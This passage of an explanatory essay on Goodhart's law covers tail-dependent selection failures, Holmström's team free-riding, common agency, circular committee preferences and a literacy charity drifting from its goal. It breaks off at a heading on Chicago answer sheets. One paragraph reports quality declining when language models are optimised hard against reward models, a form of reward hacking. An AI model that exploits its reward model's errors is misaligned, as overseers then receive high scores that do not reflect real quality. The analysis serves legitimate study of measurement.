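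If errors are independent and normally distributed, setting a higher bar for scores always raises the expected value of the goal, although by less than the scores rise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but they occur occasionally under a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law.

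Suppose a foundation receives 2,000 proposals, half of them good and worth 1, and half poor and worth 0. Each proposal's score equals its value, except that clerical errors add more than ten points to one good proposal and one poor one. If the foundation chose at random, the average value would be 0.5. If it sets the bar at a score of 1, it accepts the 1,000 good proposals and one poor one, for an average of 0.999. If it raises the bar to 10, it accepts only the two proposals with errors, and the average falls back to 0.5.

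El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error follows a power law. As the bar rises, the expected goal first increases, then drops sharply and finally returns to its level without selection. During the drop, score and goal are negatively correlated among the selected options. A worse option clears the bar only with a larger error, and under a power law, the average overshoot grows with the error required. If the density of the error falls with the power 3.5, the average overshoot is two-thirds of the required error. At a bar of 10, an option worth 0 overshoots by 6.7 on average and an option worth 1 by 6, so the very highest scores tend to belong to the worse options.

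Selecting too strictly on a measure can backfire even when it correlates closely with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, the harm in their example began only at about the top one in four million. When the goal had the thicker tail, the measure remained excellent.

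*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version for independent errors. It describes what happens to the goal's expected value as selection gets stronger. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value ends up at what it would be without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

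When error and goal are independent, selection can never do worse on average than choosing at random, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of clearing a given bar as a worse one. The reversal only makes a high bar worse than a more moderate one. Without independence, this guarantee no longer holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have heavier tails where the goal is worse. The expected goal then falls without limit as the bar rises.

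A measure can also fail when its errors have light tails. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the options' true values are normally distributed with variance 1. Options with true values between −1 and 1 are scored with a normal error of variance 4, and all others are scored exactly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the options scored with error, so options above a score threshold are worth no more than about 1 on average, however high the threshold is.

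Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes as the bar rises:

| Outcome | Correlation of score and goal among the selected | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
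| Strong | No condition | Approaches its minimum |

In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used these labels differently, calling an effect weak if further optimisation was useless and strong if it was harmful. Their power-law case with a bounded goal was strong, because the goal's expected value peaks and then falls. Under the newer definitions the case is only weak, because that value ends at the goal's average, not its minimum.

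For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal among options above a high bar m approaches

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a and b are again the variances of goal and error, and c is now their covariance. With equal variances, the fraction is one half whatever the covariance, so dependence does not alter the result for the hiring test. With a goal variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, the fraction is 0.8 if the two are independent, 0.71 if c = 1 and 1 if c = −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, and the effect is then always benign. Without that assumption the fraction could be negative, but only if score and goal were negatively correlated from the start, in which case nobody would have adopted the measure.

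Their example of a strong effect combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Something similar might happen if the weakest projects got the most flattering write-ups. Selecting the highest scores then selects the worst projects, and the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, as the selection threshold rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Once the threshold is high, doubling it cuts the expected goal to a quarter if the density of the error falls with the third power, and to an eighth if it falls with the fourth. This depends on how the example ties error to goal, so it is no reason to prefer heavy-tailed errors in general, but it shows that the error's tail alone doesn't determine how bad a measure is.

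It is an open question whether errors in real organisations have such tails, and none of the following results comes from an organisation's own metrics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback produces them, for example when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. In their simulation of such a system, the measure underestimated how addictive the content was but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while the best available version achieved 56,539. They call this result suggestive but not compelling. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and found them broadly consistent with light tails. Other researchers had nevertheless seen quality decline when they optimised hard against such models, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this decline to dependence between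 error and quality.

### Disputes over the categories

Critics of the taxonomy complain that the adversarial class is too broad. The other three classes describe how a measure diverges from its goal, while this one describes who causes the divergence. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves write that agents can produce any of the other effects, so staff who pick easy queries belong in two classes. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a similar difficulty with power. People may deliberately deceive someone powerful, which is adversarial, but they may also just give in more easily in arguments, which the essay treats as closer to regressional.

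Manheim later divided failures with several agents into accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing or filtering, and co-opting another agent's goal. In accidental steering, several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. Each change might be safe on its own, but together they move the system into a region where the measure no longer works. None of these agents is an adversary, so the finer division addresses part of the complaint.

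A rival scheme, Mateusz's *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, has no separate adversarial class. It traces every Goodhart problem to a mistaken belief about causes. The principal may be wrong about which things influence which, the form of that influence, or the random part. An adversary is then just one reason why the world in which the principal acts differs from the one in which it learned its model. This scheme is tidier, but it leaves out whether the source of a problem will adapt to a correction, which a manager needs to know. Staff who lose one way of inflating a bonus may look for another, whereas a wind gauge will not respond to a correction. It seems better to keep the three statistical mechanisms and ask separately, for each case, whether somebody with other aims is causing it.

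The complaint about the regressional class is that Goodhart was not describing regression to the mean, and as history this is right. In the hiring test, expected ability is half the score for ordinary and exceptional candidates alike, so the statistical regularity has not collapsed. Hennessy and Goodhart's model also supports the complaint, since its Goodhart bias comes entirely from manipulation. Strathern's wording fits the regressional class a little better, because the test does become worse at distinguishing among the candidates it has selected.

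The class is still worth keeping for a practical reason: selecting on a noisy score can produce either harmless regression or outright reversal, depending on how the errors are distributed, and the principal may not know that distribution. The foundation with the two clerical slips also did nothing but select on a noisy score, and a higher bar made its results worse.

### Which variants need separate interests

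Only the adversarial variant requires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. A firm whose employees fully shared its goals could still hire people who did well on a test by luck, rely on a rule outside the range where it works, or copy its competitors' lunches. The principal-agent problem can make the other three variants worse, because agents may seek out the errors that favour them.

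Separate interests do not imply a plan to deceive. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a measure can fail in this way without anyone intending it or being aware of it. Its biological examples include a mother's body selecting embryos by a chemical signal that stands in for their quality. An embryo that produces more of the signal is more likely to survive, whatever its quality, so selection can favour a stronger signal without any embryo intending it. The paper also stresses that the divergence is often only partial, because other pressures keep the proxy close to the goal.

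## Would a perfect measure of the common goal solve the problem?

A measure can fail even when everyone in an organisation wants the same thing. To see whether divided interests do harm on their own, suppose an organisation's whole goal is a collective result that it can measure exactly. Nobody can then raise the measure without serving the goal. A single agent who did not mind risk would reach the first best if paid the full value of the result. A group of agents generally would not, because the measure shows what they produced together, not what each did.

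### Holmström's theorem on teams

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed a team that can observe its total output but not any member's effort. He proved that no rule for sharing out exactly what the team produces makes efficient effort an equilibrium, a situation where no member can gain by changing their own effort while the others keep theirs the same.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full argument. Each of n members chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ). Their efforts together produce output x, measured in money. The total surplus is output minus everyone's costs. A sharing rule pays member i sᵢ(x), and these payments always add up to x.

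The surplus is largest when each member works until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to output:

vᵢ′ = ∂x/∂aᵢ

But members left to themselves stop when a little more effort costs as much as it adds to their own pay:

vᵢ′ = sᵢ′ × ∂x/∂aᵢ

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′ = 1 for every member, meaning that each member receives the whole of every extra pound the team earns. A team of n members would then have to pay out n pounds for each extra pound it earned, but it would have only that one extra pound to distribute.

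Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth rules, and a team might prefer a rule with a jump, such as a bonus that members lose if output falls below some threshold. The complete proof starts with output that falls short of the efficient level by a small amount, ε. Any member could have caused the shortfall by working slightly less, saving about ε in effort. Since nobody can tell who did it, the rule must cut every member's pay by at least that much to deter them all. With n members, total pay must therefore fall by at least about nε, but if the team shares out exactly what it produces, total pay falls by only ε.

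### Ten members with equal shares

Suppose a team has ten members, its output is the sum of their efforts, and effort *a* costs a member ½*a*². Each unit of effort adds one unit of output, and the marginal cost of effort is *a*, so the efficient effort is *a* = 1. The team then produces 10 at a total cost of 5, leaving a surplus of 5, or 0.5 per member.

With equal shares, a member receives a tenth of any extra output and so chooses a = 0.1. Output is 1, the total cost is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, and the surplus is 0.95 instead of 5, which leaves each member with 0.095.

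All ten would gain if all worked harder, but a member who supplied 1 while the others stayed at 0.1 would receive only 0.19 for effort that costs 0.5. If the other nine were already supplying 1, a member who cut back to 0.1 would raise their own gain from 0.5 to 0.905. Economists call this free-riding. Dividing output in unequal fixed percentages would lower the surplus. Each member's effort equals their share, so output would still be 1, but the total cost would rise. If one member received everything, that member would supply 1, the others nothing, and the surplus would be 0.5.

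The loss grows with the size of the team. Each of n members supplies 1/n, so output stays at 1 however many people join.

| Members | Effort of each | Output | Surplus | First-best surplus | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 | 2% |

In the theorem, the rule for dividing the members' joint output affects how much they produce. If the total were fixed, one member's loss would be another's gain, but the ten members with equal shares make 1 instead of 10, and all of them are poorer as a result.

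### An owner who withholds pay

Holmström's solution was to stop requiring the team to share out everything it produces. In the example, an outside owner could promise each member 0.8 if output reaches 10 and nothing if it falls short. A member who expects the others to supply 1 each then does better by also supplying 1, for a gain of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, than by supplying less and losing the whole payment. The members gain 3 in total and the owner keeps the remaining 2, which brings the surplus back to 5. Holmström saw this as a reason firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

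The team needs an outsider because its own threat would not be credible. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that if output came to 9.9, the members would all rather abandon the contract and share the 9.9 than throw it away. An owner with a right to the money would object. Rasmusen describes the owner as an agent of the agents, since the members need someone whose job is to hold them to their own agreement.

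But the owner now gains when the team fails. At an output of 10 the owner keeps 2, and at an output of 9 the owner keeps all 9. The owner could therefore pay one member 1 to stay idle, more than the 0.3 that member would gain by working, and still keep 8. The other nine members would get nothing for their work. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this kind of hidden action by the owner can make the arrangement impossible to believe in. They offered it as the reason why firms more often pay for supervision than use a scheme like Holmström's, which would save that expense.

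Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, designed a payment for the principal that removes the incentive to cheat. But in the example, if the owner receives no more after a failure than after a success, the money withheld from the members must go to someone else or be wasted. A recipient who could influence the work would face the same temptation as the owner.

The scheme is also fragile because output may depend on luck, even when the team measures it perfectly. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that such a harsh penalty does not work when the link between effort and outcome is uncertain. If bad luck pushed output just below 10 half the time, a hard-working member could expect only 0.4 for effort costing 0.5, and would do better to stay idle.

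Even without luck, members may settle on a different equilibrium. If nobody else works, one member would need to supply all 10 units of effort, at a cost of 50, to earn 0.8, so everyone stays idle. In another equilibrium, one member does nothing and the other nine supply 1.11 each, at a cost of about 0.62 each. All ten earn 0.8, so working is still worthwhile for the nine.

### Where free-riding is weaker

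The theorem assumes, among other things, that members value money in proportion to its amount and so do not mind risk. Rasmusen shows that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes reach the first best while still sharing out all its output. In what he calls a "massacre" contract, a shortfall triggers a draw in which one member wins the entire output and the others pay that member a fine. The team as a whole loses no money in the draw, so the threat deters members only because they dislike risk. The contract works if they dislike risk enough or can pay large enough fines. But if output did fall short, they would all want to cancel the draw, so it must take place before they can renegotiate. Rasmusen concedes that people may find random punishment morally distressing.

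In their survey of the theory, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) report that free-riding is less of a concern when members' contributions depend on one another. Suppose the ten members' output is ten times the smallest effort among them, as when a product is only as good as its worst component. With equal shares, each member's pay equals the smallest effort. If the other nine supply 1, a member who supplies 0.9 loses 0.1 in pay and saves only 0.095 in effort, so nobody wants to cut back. Equal shares now achieve the full surplus of 5. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that more effort by any one member always raises output. However, if the other nine supply nothing, the tenth has no reason to work either. The survey finds more generally that when pay is based on collective results, an equilibrium in which everyone works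 can exist beside one in which everyone shirks.

Fleckinger and colleagues also describe models in which members deal with each other repeatedly and can reward good conduct later. In other models, the team can use some information about individuals, such as a ranking of their performance, to run an efficient contest. Colleagues often know more about each other's effort than a manager does, so a manager could pay them to report a colleague who shirks and fine them if that colleague then succeeds. But members could agree to shirk together and report that everyone had worked hard. Most of these remedies add information about individuals or use relationships outside the pay rule, as do culture and a shared mission. A more exact measure of total output would not help, since the theorem already assumes a perfect one.

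### One agent with several principals

The team's members at least agree on what counts as a good result, but some agents have several principals who disagree. Economists call this common agency or the multiple-principal problem. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, give the example of a brand manager in a firm with a matrix structure, who may report to both the head of marketing and the head of finance. The two want different things, and each controls part of the manager's rewards. Another example is a company that pays taxes to both state and federal governments, which may want different balances between efficiency and fairness. Some agents take on several principals by contract. Agents and brokers, who often represented several manufacturers at once, handled more than $85 billion of the $695 billion of American wholesale trade recorded in the 1972 census.

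In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals announce their reward schemes separately and at the same time. They cannot see what the agent does, but they all see the outcome. The agent responds only to the total reward. If marketing adds £3 for each unit of advertising work and finance deducts £2, the manager responds as if to a single £1 bonus. Each principal can therefore cancel the others' offers and set the total it prefers. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so the combined scheme always gets the agent to take the chosen action as cheaply as possible.

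The chosen action may still be the wrong one. Bernheim and Whinston prove that principals who act separately reach an efficient result if and only if they could have reached the first best by acting together. This is possible when the agent does not mind risk, because each principal can hand over its entire gain or loss from the work in return for a fixed fee, and the agent then weighs all their interests at once. If the agent dislikes risk, even united principals fall short of the first best, and acting separately generally adds a further loss.

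The single-task model gives an idea of its size. One principal, or several acting together, would set the share of output paid to the agent at 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where rσ²c″ combines the agent's dislike of risk, the amount of luck and how quickly effort becomes burdensome. If J principals set their rates separately, and the agent's cost of effort is quadratic, the rates add up to

α = 1 / (1 + J × rσ²c″)

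With rσ²c″ = 1, principals acting together would set a share of 1/2. Two acting separately would set 1/3 and ten would set 1/11, and the ten would achieve only a third of the joint gain they could have had by acting together. A principal that strengthens the incentive has to compensate the agent for all the added risk, but takes into account only part of the benefit to the others. The formula holds whether or not the principals agree, provided their gains from a unit of output add up to 1, as when one gains 3 and another loses 2. A weak overall incentive can therefore result from principals who each offer strong incentives in opposite directions.

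Bernheim and Whinston argue that economists can treat a company's shareholders as one principal even when they disagree, because company procedures guarantee a collective decision on managers' pay. But a procedure for reaching decisions does not guarantee that they will be consistent.

### A committee that prefers in a circle

Suppose three school trustees must decide which aim the school should put first: preparing pupils for jobs, encouraging their curiosity or making them informed citizens. Each trustee has a clear ranking.

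| Trustee | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Jobs | Curiosity | Citizenship |
| Ben | Curiosity | Citizenship | Jobs |
| Carla | Citizenship | Jobs | Curiosity |

Asha and Carla prefer jobs to curiosity, Asha and Ben prefer curiosity to citizenship, and Ben and Carla prefer citizenship to jobs. The majority's preferences therefore run in a circle, even though each trustee's own preferences do not.

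No measure can represent these preferences, however good the data. It would have to score jobs above curiosity, curiosity above citizenship and citizenship above jobs, and no three numbers can do that. If the trustees vote on two aims and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. So whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the school's goal. Whichever aim wins, two of the three trustees would vote to replace it with another aim.

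Disagreement doesn't always lead to a circle. If the trustees were choosing between a low, a medium and a high budget, and each preferred budgets closer to their own favourite, the middle trustee's favourite would beat either alternative. The trustees could also avoid the circle by scoring how much each aim matters to them and adding up the scores. Bernheim and Whinston's principals can do this easily because all their gains and losses are in money. But the trustees would first have to agree on a common scale, and they may disagree about that as much as about the aims.

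In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) uses education as an example of this problem, since its possible aims are hard to measure and often conflict. He warns that a compromise measure may produce incoherent incentives if it leaves the conflict unresolved. He thinks structured discussion can sometimes produce a goal that everyone finds acceptable, if not ideal. When it can't, he thinks using an incoherent measure is often worse than doing nothing.

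## How do individual choices add up to a drift that nobody chose?

Many organisations have an aim that everyone accepts and still end up doing something else. Suppose a charity teaches adults to read, and its founders care most about people who cannot read at all. Ten years later, most of its learners could already read fairly well when they enrolled, though nobody at the charity ever decided to turn beginners away.

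Four ordinary habits could make the charity drift from its goal without anyone choosing it. The charity divides the goal into smaller targets, promotes people who meet them, gives more money to branches that do well, and relies on figures wherever the goal is unclear.

### Dividing the goal

The charity's board cannot observe how many people learned to read because of its courses, so it counts how many learners complete one. Completions take a year to show up, so regional managers watch monthly attendance. Branch managers want good attendance figures, so they judge tutors by the number of learners in their classes. Each measure is a reasonable stand-in for the one above it.

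Large organisations have to split big goals into smaller, clearer ones, and teams of AI agents divide their tasks in much the same way. Manheim argues in the Ribbonfarm essay that people reach even the achievements that look like one huge coordinated effort this way. It works well when the parts are independent. A shop can sell goods without knowing how to make them, and a distributor only has to deliver them safely and on time. But some goals do not divide cleanly, and simple targets do not keep the parts of an organisation consistent with one another.

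Small mismatches can accumulate as a goal is passed down through a series of measures. In the linear bonus model, the cosine of an angle expresses how well a measure matches a goal, with 1 for a perfect match. Suppose, for illustration, that the cosine is 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees) at each of three steps: from the goal to completions, from completions to attendance, and from attendance to class size. If the three errors are unrelated, the cosines multiply, and the cosine between class size and the goal is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If all three errors are in the same direction, the angles add up to about 78 degrees and the cosine is only about 0.22.

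The best possible bonus on class size therefore achieves 53 per cent of the first-best gain (0.73 squared) if the errors are unrelated and 5 per cent (0.22 squared) if they lean the same way. But a branch manager who treats attendance as the goal will see a cosine of 0.9 and set too strong a bonus. With all the measures on the same scale, that bonus achieves 50 per cent of the first-best gain if the errors are unrelated. If they lean the same way, it causes a loss equal to 42 per cent of that gain, and the charity would do better to pay no bonus.

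At this charity, the errors probably are in the same direction. Beginners are less likely to complete a course, they miss more lessons when they get discouraged, and they need small classes, so all three measures count against them for being hard to teach. Wherever some cases are much harder than others, a count of finished work will tend to undervalue the hard ones. But errors can also offset each other. If the regional managers tracked attendance among beginners only, their measure might undo part of the board's error.

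### Promoting people who score well

Suppose ten of the charity's 20 branch managers prefer to admit beginners, and ten prefer people who can nearly read. Each year the two managers with the lowest completion rates leave, and those with the highest rates train the replacements. If completion depends only on whom a branch admits, all ten managers who prefer beginners will have left after five years, even though none of the original 20 changed their admissions to raise their completion rate.

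*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* summarises a model of science by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which researchers who publish a lot are more likely to pass on their methods. Smaldino and McElreath assume that some method can always raise output by sacrificing rigour, and they find that less rigorous methods take over under most plausible conditions. Nobody in their model responds to an incentive. The same kind of selection produces regressional and extremal effects, but here it repeats, and each round starts from the methods that spread in the last one.

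Promotion may also affect the measures themselves. A manager promoted for high completion rates has good reason to think that completion rates identify good managers, and may now set next year's targets. That would make a poor measure hard to replace even if nobody defended it out of self-interest. This is plausible, but Smaldino and McElreath's model does not test it, because the measure in their model never changes.

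### Competing for resources

If the charity divides its budget by completions, a branch that keeps admitting beginners will lose money, then tutors, then classrooms. Its share of the charity's work shrinks even if its manager never gives in. Oliver Braganza's *Proxyeconomics* examines whether people who care about the goal can resist this pressure. Smaldino and McElreath's model could not answer that because the researchers it simulates have no goals. It also leaves out the benefits of competition, which can encourage effort and reward talent.

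Braganza simulated 100 agents, which could stand for people, laboratories or companies. Each has a practice, represented by an angle θ, and chooses how much effort to make. The results are

goal value = effort × cos(γ − θ)

proxy value = effort × cos θ

where γ is the angle between proxy and goal. In the main case γ is 45 degrees. An agent whose practice serves only the proxy has θ = 0, and one whose practice serves only the goal has θ = 45. If both make an effort of 10, the first scores 10 on the proxy and contributes 7.1 to the goal, while the second scores 7.1 and contributes 10. To match the first agent's score, the second would need an effort of 14.1. Because the cost of effort rises with its square, that would cost twice as much.

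The agents compete on the proxy alone. At a competition level of 0.9, the top 10 per cent are winners and are safe, while each loser typically has a 10 per cent chance of elimination in each round. A newcomer replaces each eliminated agent and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random change, but does not inherit the winner's talent, which makes effort easier. Agents adjust their effort as they watch the others' scores, and they weigh a shortfall from the safe level more than twice as heavily as an equal margin above it.

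Braganza first gave the agents no concern for the goal. Over 100 rounds, their average practice moved towards the proxy, and faster when competition was stronger. But contributions to the goal were highest at a moderate competition level of about 0.6. With less competition, agents had little reason to work. At 0.9, many gave up, especially those whose practices served the goal, including some very talented ones. Some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners did.

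An organisation that sees only the proxy could easily get the level of competition wrong. When Braganza set γ to 90 degrees, so that purely proxy-oriented work did nothing for the goal, proxy scores still peaked at about 0.6, but performance on the goal was best with much less competition.

Braganza then gave the agents a moderate wish to serve the goal and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. The drift towards the proxy stopped short of the extreme, because agents whose practices had moved too far got so little satisfaction from their work that they did not make enough effort to survive. Under stronger competition, the population reached this point sooner, but the point hardly changed. In the result, which Braganza calls *lock-in*, the agents value the goal and know that they contribute little to it, but the system stays where it is. When Braganza let them choose their practices as well as their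 effort, they settled much faster, at an average angle about twice as far from the pure proxy.

This supports part of the explanation for drift. Competition on a proxy can move a whole population away from a goal that every member cares about, and the members' concern can limit the movement without reversing it. But the model is a simulation that holds the proxy fixed and includes no outside check on drift. Economists often assume that a firm with badly chosen incentives will lose out to other firms, which would limit its drift. Braganza doubts that anything comparable limits drift in a whole system such as science. A charity may be closer to science than to a firm in this respect, because its learners do not pay for the courses and its donors may look at the same completion figures as the board.

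### Filling in a vague goal

The founders wanted to "help adults to read", which could mean teaching people who cannot read at all, or helping weak readers to pass a test for a better job. Manheim calls such aims *underspecified goals*, and thinks most organisations have them. These goals are often harmless. A small start-up can manage with little more than a good idea, because everyone in it can talk to everyone else.

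According to Manheim, vague goals do more harm as an organisation grows. It takes on employees who mainly want a secure job or a large payout, and investors who want a return. The founders have to delegate to people they do not know well, so they use measures in place of trust. Staff who cannot tell whether their work serves the goal still have to justify their jobs, and a figure is the easiest justification to find. Manheim argues that this affects even people whose own aims match the organisation's. At the charity, a branch manager defending a budget can point to completions, and nobody can reply that beginners matter more, because the charity never decided whether they do.

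Manheim's evidence for this is thin, mostly personal experience and a television comedy about a start-up. If the argument is right, though, departments with clear goals should be quicker than others in the same organisation to drop a figure that has stopped being useful. Vagueness also makes drift harder to establish. If the founders never said which adults they meant, a critic who says the charity has abandoned its purpose may only be interpreting that purpose differently.

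Public agencies often cannot fix this vagueness themselves. James Q. Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy* lists three constraints that private firms face to a much smaller degree. Agencies may not keep their earnings for the benefit of their members, they cannot freely decide how to use staff and money, and they must serve goals that others choose. Legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups hold much of the control. According to a summary by the US Office of Justice Programs, the book traces much of the inflexibility and inefficiency of American agencies to the political system around them rather than to the people who run them. Political scientists who write about "bureaucratic drift", by contrast, usually mean that officials follow their own preferences instead of the legislature's.

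### Wilson's four types of agency

Wilson's four types depend on whether managers can observe activities and whether they can observe results. Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, found examples of all four in New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. The last column of the table is an inference from what managers can and cannot see.

| Type | Activities observable? | Results observable? | Example from the ministry | Likely drift |
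|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people | Towards the results that are easiest to count |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice | Towards correct procedure and volume of work |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people into work | Towards easy cases and hidden shortcuts |
| Coping | No | No | Protecting children | Towards complete records and few complaints |

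Managers of a pension office can see whether payments went out and reached the right people, but they may still focus on speed and neglect courtesy. Policy advisers are harder to judge. A ministry can count their papers but may never learn whether their advice improved anything, so producing papers can become the purpose of the work.

Wilson's example of a procedural organisation was an army in peacetime. Its officers can watch every drill but cannot find out whether the unit would win a war. In wartime, the army becomes a craft organisation, because commanders learn who won the battle but cannot see what each soldier did. Similarly, an employment adviser's manager can see which clients found a job, but not whether the adviser chose clients who would have found one anyway.

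Child protection is the hardest case because social workers visit families alone, and the effects of their work may take years to appear and depend on many other people. A manager can see only a few things, such as the number of visits and whether anyone complained. Wilson thought that managers in coping organisations like this tend to concentrate on whatever activity is easiest to measure, as officials in Hanoi did when they paid for rat tails.

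An organisation's type depends partly on what it tries to find out. The literacy charity could test its learners' reading before the course and a year after it, which would bring it closer to the craft type. The type also depends on the level of detail considered. Tavich points out that a ministry can easily count the children a social worker sees but cannot observe what happens in each visit. A single task may also contain parts of different types. Paying pensions is production work, but preventing pension fraud takes much more discretion. Wilson warned readers to use the typology "with caution".

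Hofstede (1980) had already classified activities by whether their outputs are measurable, and also asked whether their objectives are ambiguous. Ambiguity matters to Wilson's second question because managers cannot observe a result until they have decided what counts as one.

New Zealand's experience suggests that governments find it hard to accommodate these differences. Its Public Finance Act of 1989 treats every organisation as if it did production work. *Getting Better* (Gregory, 2018) argues that the state reforms there were too "mechanistic" and forced the work of government into artificial pairs such as outputs and outcomes. Measuring results instead of activities does not easily solve the problem. *Shifting from Output to Outcome* (Rajala, Laihonen and Vakkuri, 2017) reviewed the debate and found several arguments that encourage politicians and managers to keep measuring outputs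 and ignore outcomes.

There is some evidence that the typology captures real differences. *Measuring organization* (2013) used statistical models of air quality to compare three ways of classifying American state environmental agencies. The most common classification may be the weakest of the three, and Wilson's showed some advantages. Because air quality is a result, this comparison cannot show whether agencies of each type drift in the direction the table suggests.

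### Rules that become ends

Long before anyone spoke of Goodhart's law, sociologists were explaining why organisations lose sight of their goals, and some of their explanations do not depend on measurement.

Robert Merton described *goal displacement* in a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. A bureaucracy needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and designs their careers to reward it. Over time, the staff come to treat the rules as an end rather than a means. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had gone to Antarctica as a member of an American expedition, but American officials refused him citizenship because the journey had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required.

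That decision improved no one's figures. On a Goodhart account, officials will bend a rule if doing so raises a score that matters to them, whereas on Merton's account they will follow it even if the score suffers. The two accounts overlap where inspectors count breaches of procedure, because compliance is then itself a proxy.

Merton's mechanism can also reinforce itself. Behn's *The Big Questions of Public Management* describes a cycle in which procedural rules prevent agencies from producing results, and the poor results lead to more procedural rules. But formal rules do not always have this effect. *Two types of bureaucracy* (Adler, 1996) distinguishes rules that managers use to force effort and compliance from rules that help employees master their tasks. A checklist that reminds a tutor how to assess a new learner is the helpful kind, and a tutor's attachment to it does the charity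 no harm.

### Leaders who protect their positions

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, studied the German Social Democrats, a party that should have been unusually resistant to drift because it stood for equality and democracy. Yet a small group of leaders ran it. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels argued that any large organisation needs full-time officials, who gain skills, information and control of funds that ordinary members lack. These officials come to depend on their posts for income and standing, so they avoid any action that might endanger the organisation, including action that its original purpose requires.

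Michels's account predicts that drift will serve the people at the top, that it can happen even where the goal is clear and members can see the results, and that leaders will keep a poor measure if it makes them look good. In a pure Goodhart account, a poor measure misleads leaders as much as everybody else, so they should welcome a better one. Michels's leaders do in a sense choose the drift, though they may sincerely believe that the cause cannot survive without the party.

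### Structures kept for appearance

John Meyer and Brian Rowan suggested in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that much formal structure exists to satisfy outsiders. An organisation keeps its legitimacy and funding by having the departments, plans and evaluations that people regard as proper, whether or not these help with the work. Because such structures might hinder the work, the organisation keeps them separate from what its staff do every day, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. The charity, for example, might open an evaluation office because donors expect one, publish completion rates every spring and leave its tutors to teach as they always have.

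Here the measure fails because nobody inside the organisation acts on it, which is almost the reverse of a Goodhart effect. The published figures may be a poor guide to the goal, but they should not get worse over time or under stronger pressure from the board. Organisations are also likely to adopt measures because others have them. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker reported a pattern like this in a 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935. Where states did not require the reform, a city's characteristics helped to predict whether it adopted early, but not whether it adopted late, when the reform had become accepted practice.

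### How to tell the explanations apart

The charity could test what caused the drift by ending all rewards for completions while keeping its rules, leaders and published reports the same. If the rewards were the cause, branches should start to admit more beginners. Merton would expect no change if staff had come to see the admission rules as right in themselves. Meyer and Rowan would also expect no change, but in their account the old enrolment records should show that admissions had not changed when the charity introduced the measure.

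To test Michels's explanation, someone could offer the board an independent reading test for all learners. Leaders who had trusted a poor measure would probably welcome it, while those protecting their positions would probably find reasons to refuse, especially if they expected bad results.

A slow response to the end of rewards would be harder to interpret. If selection caused the drift, the remaining managers learned their practices from people who preferred good readers, and they may continue them without any reward, as Merton's officials would. The charity could distinguish between these two explanations by hiring some managers from outside and letting them decide whom to admit. If the old practices depended on who held the job, the newcomers' branches should differ from the start and stay different. If the charity's training and career ladder create the attachment to its rules, the newcomers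 should gradually start to run their branches like everyone else.

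## What happens in real organisations when targets carry rewards?

To find out whether a rewarded measure still reflects its goal, a researcher needs a separate measure of the goal that the reward has not affected. Few organisations have one, so the detailed evidence comes from a small number of unusual cases. In Chicago, for example, the school system let two economists retest some of its pupils.

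### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

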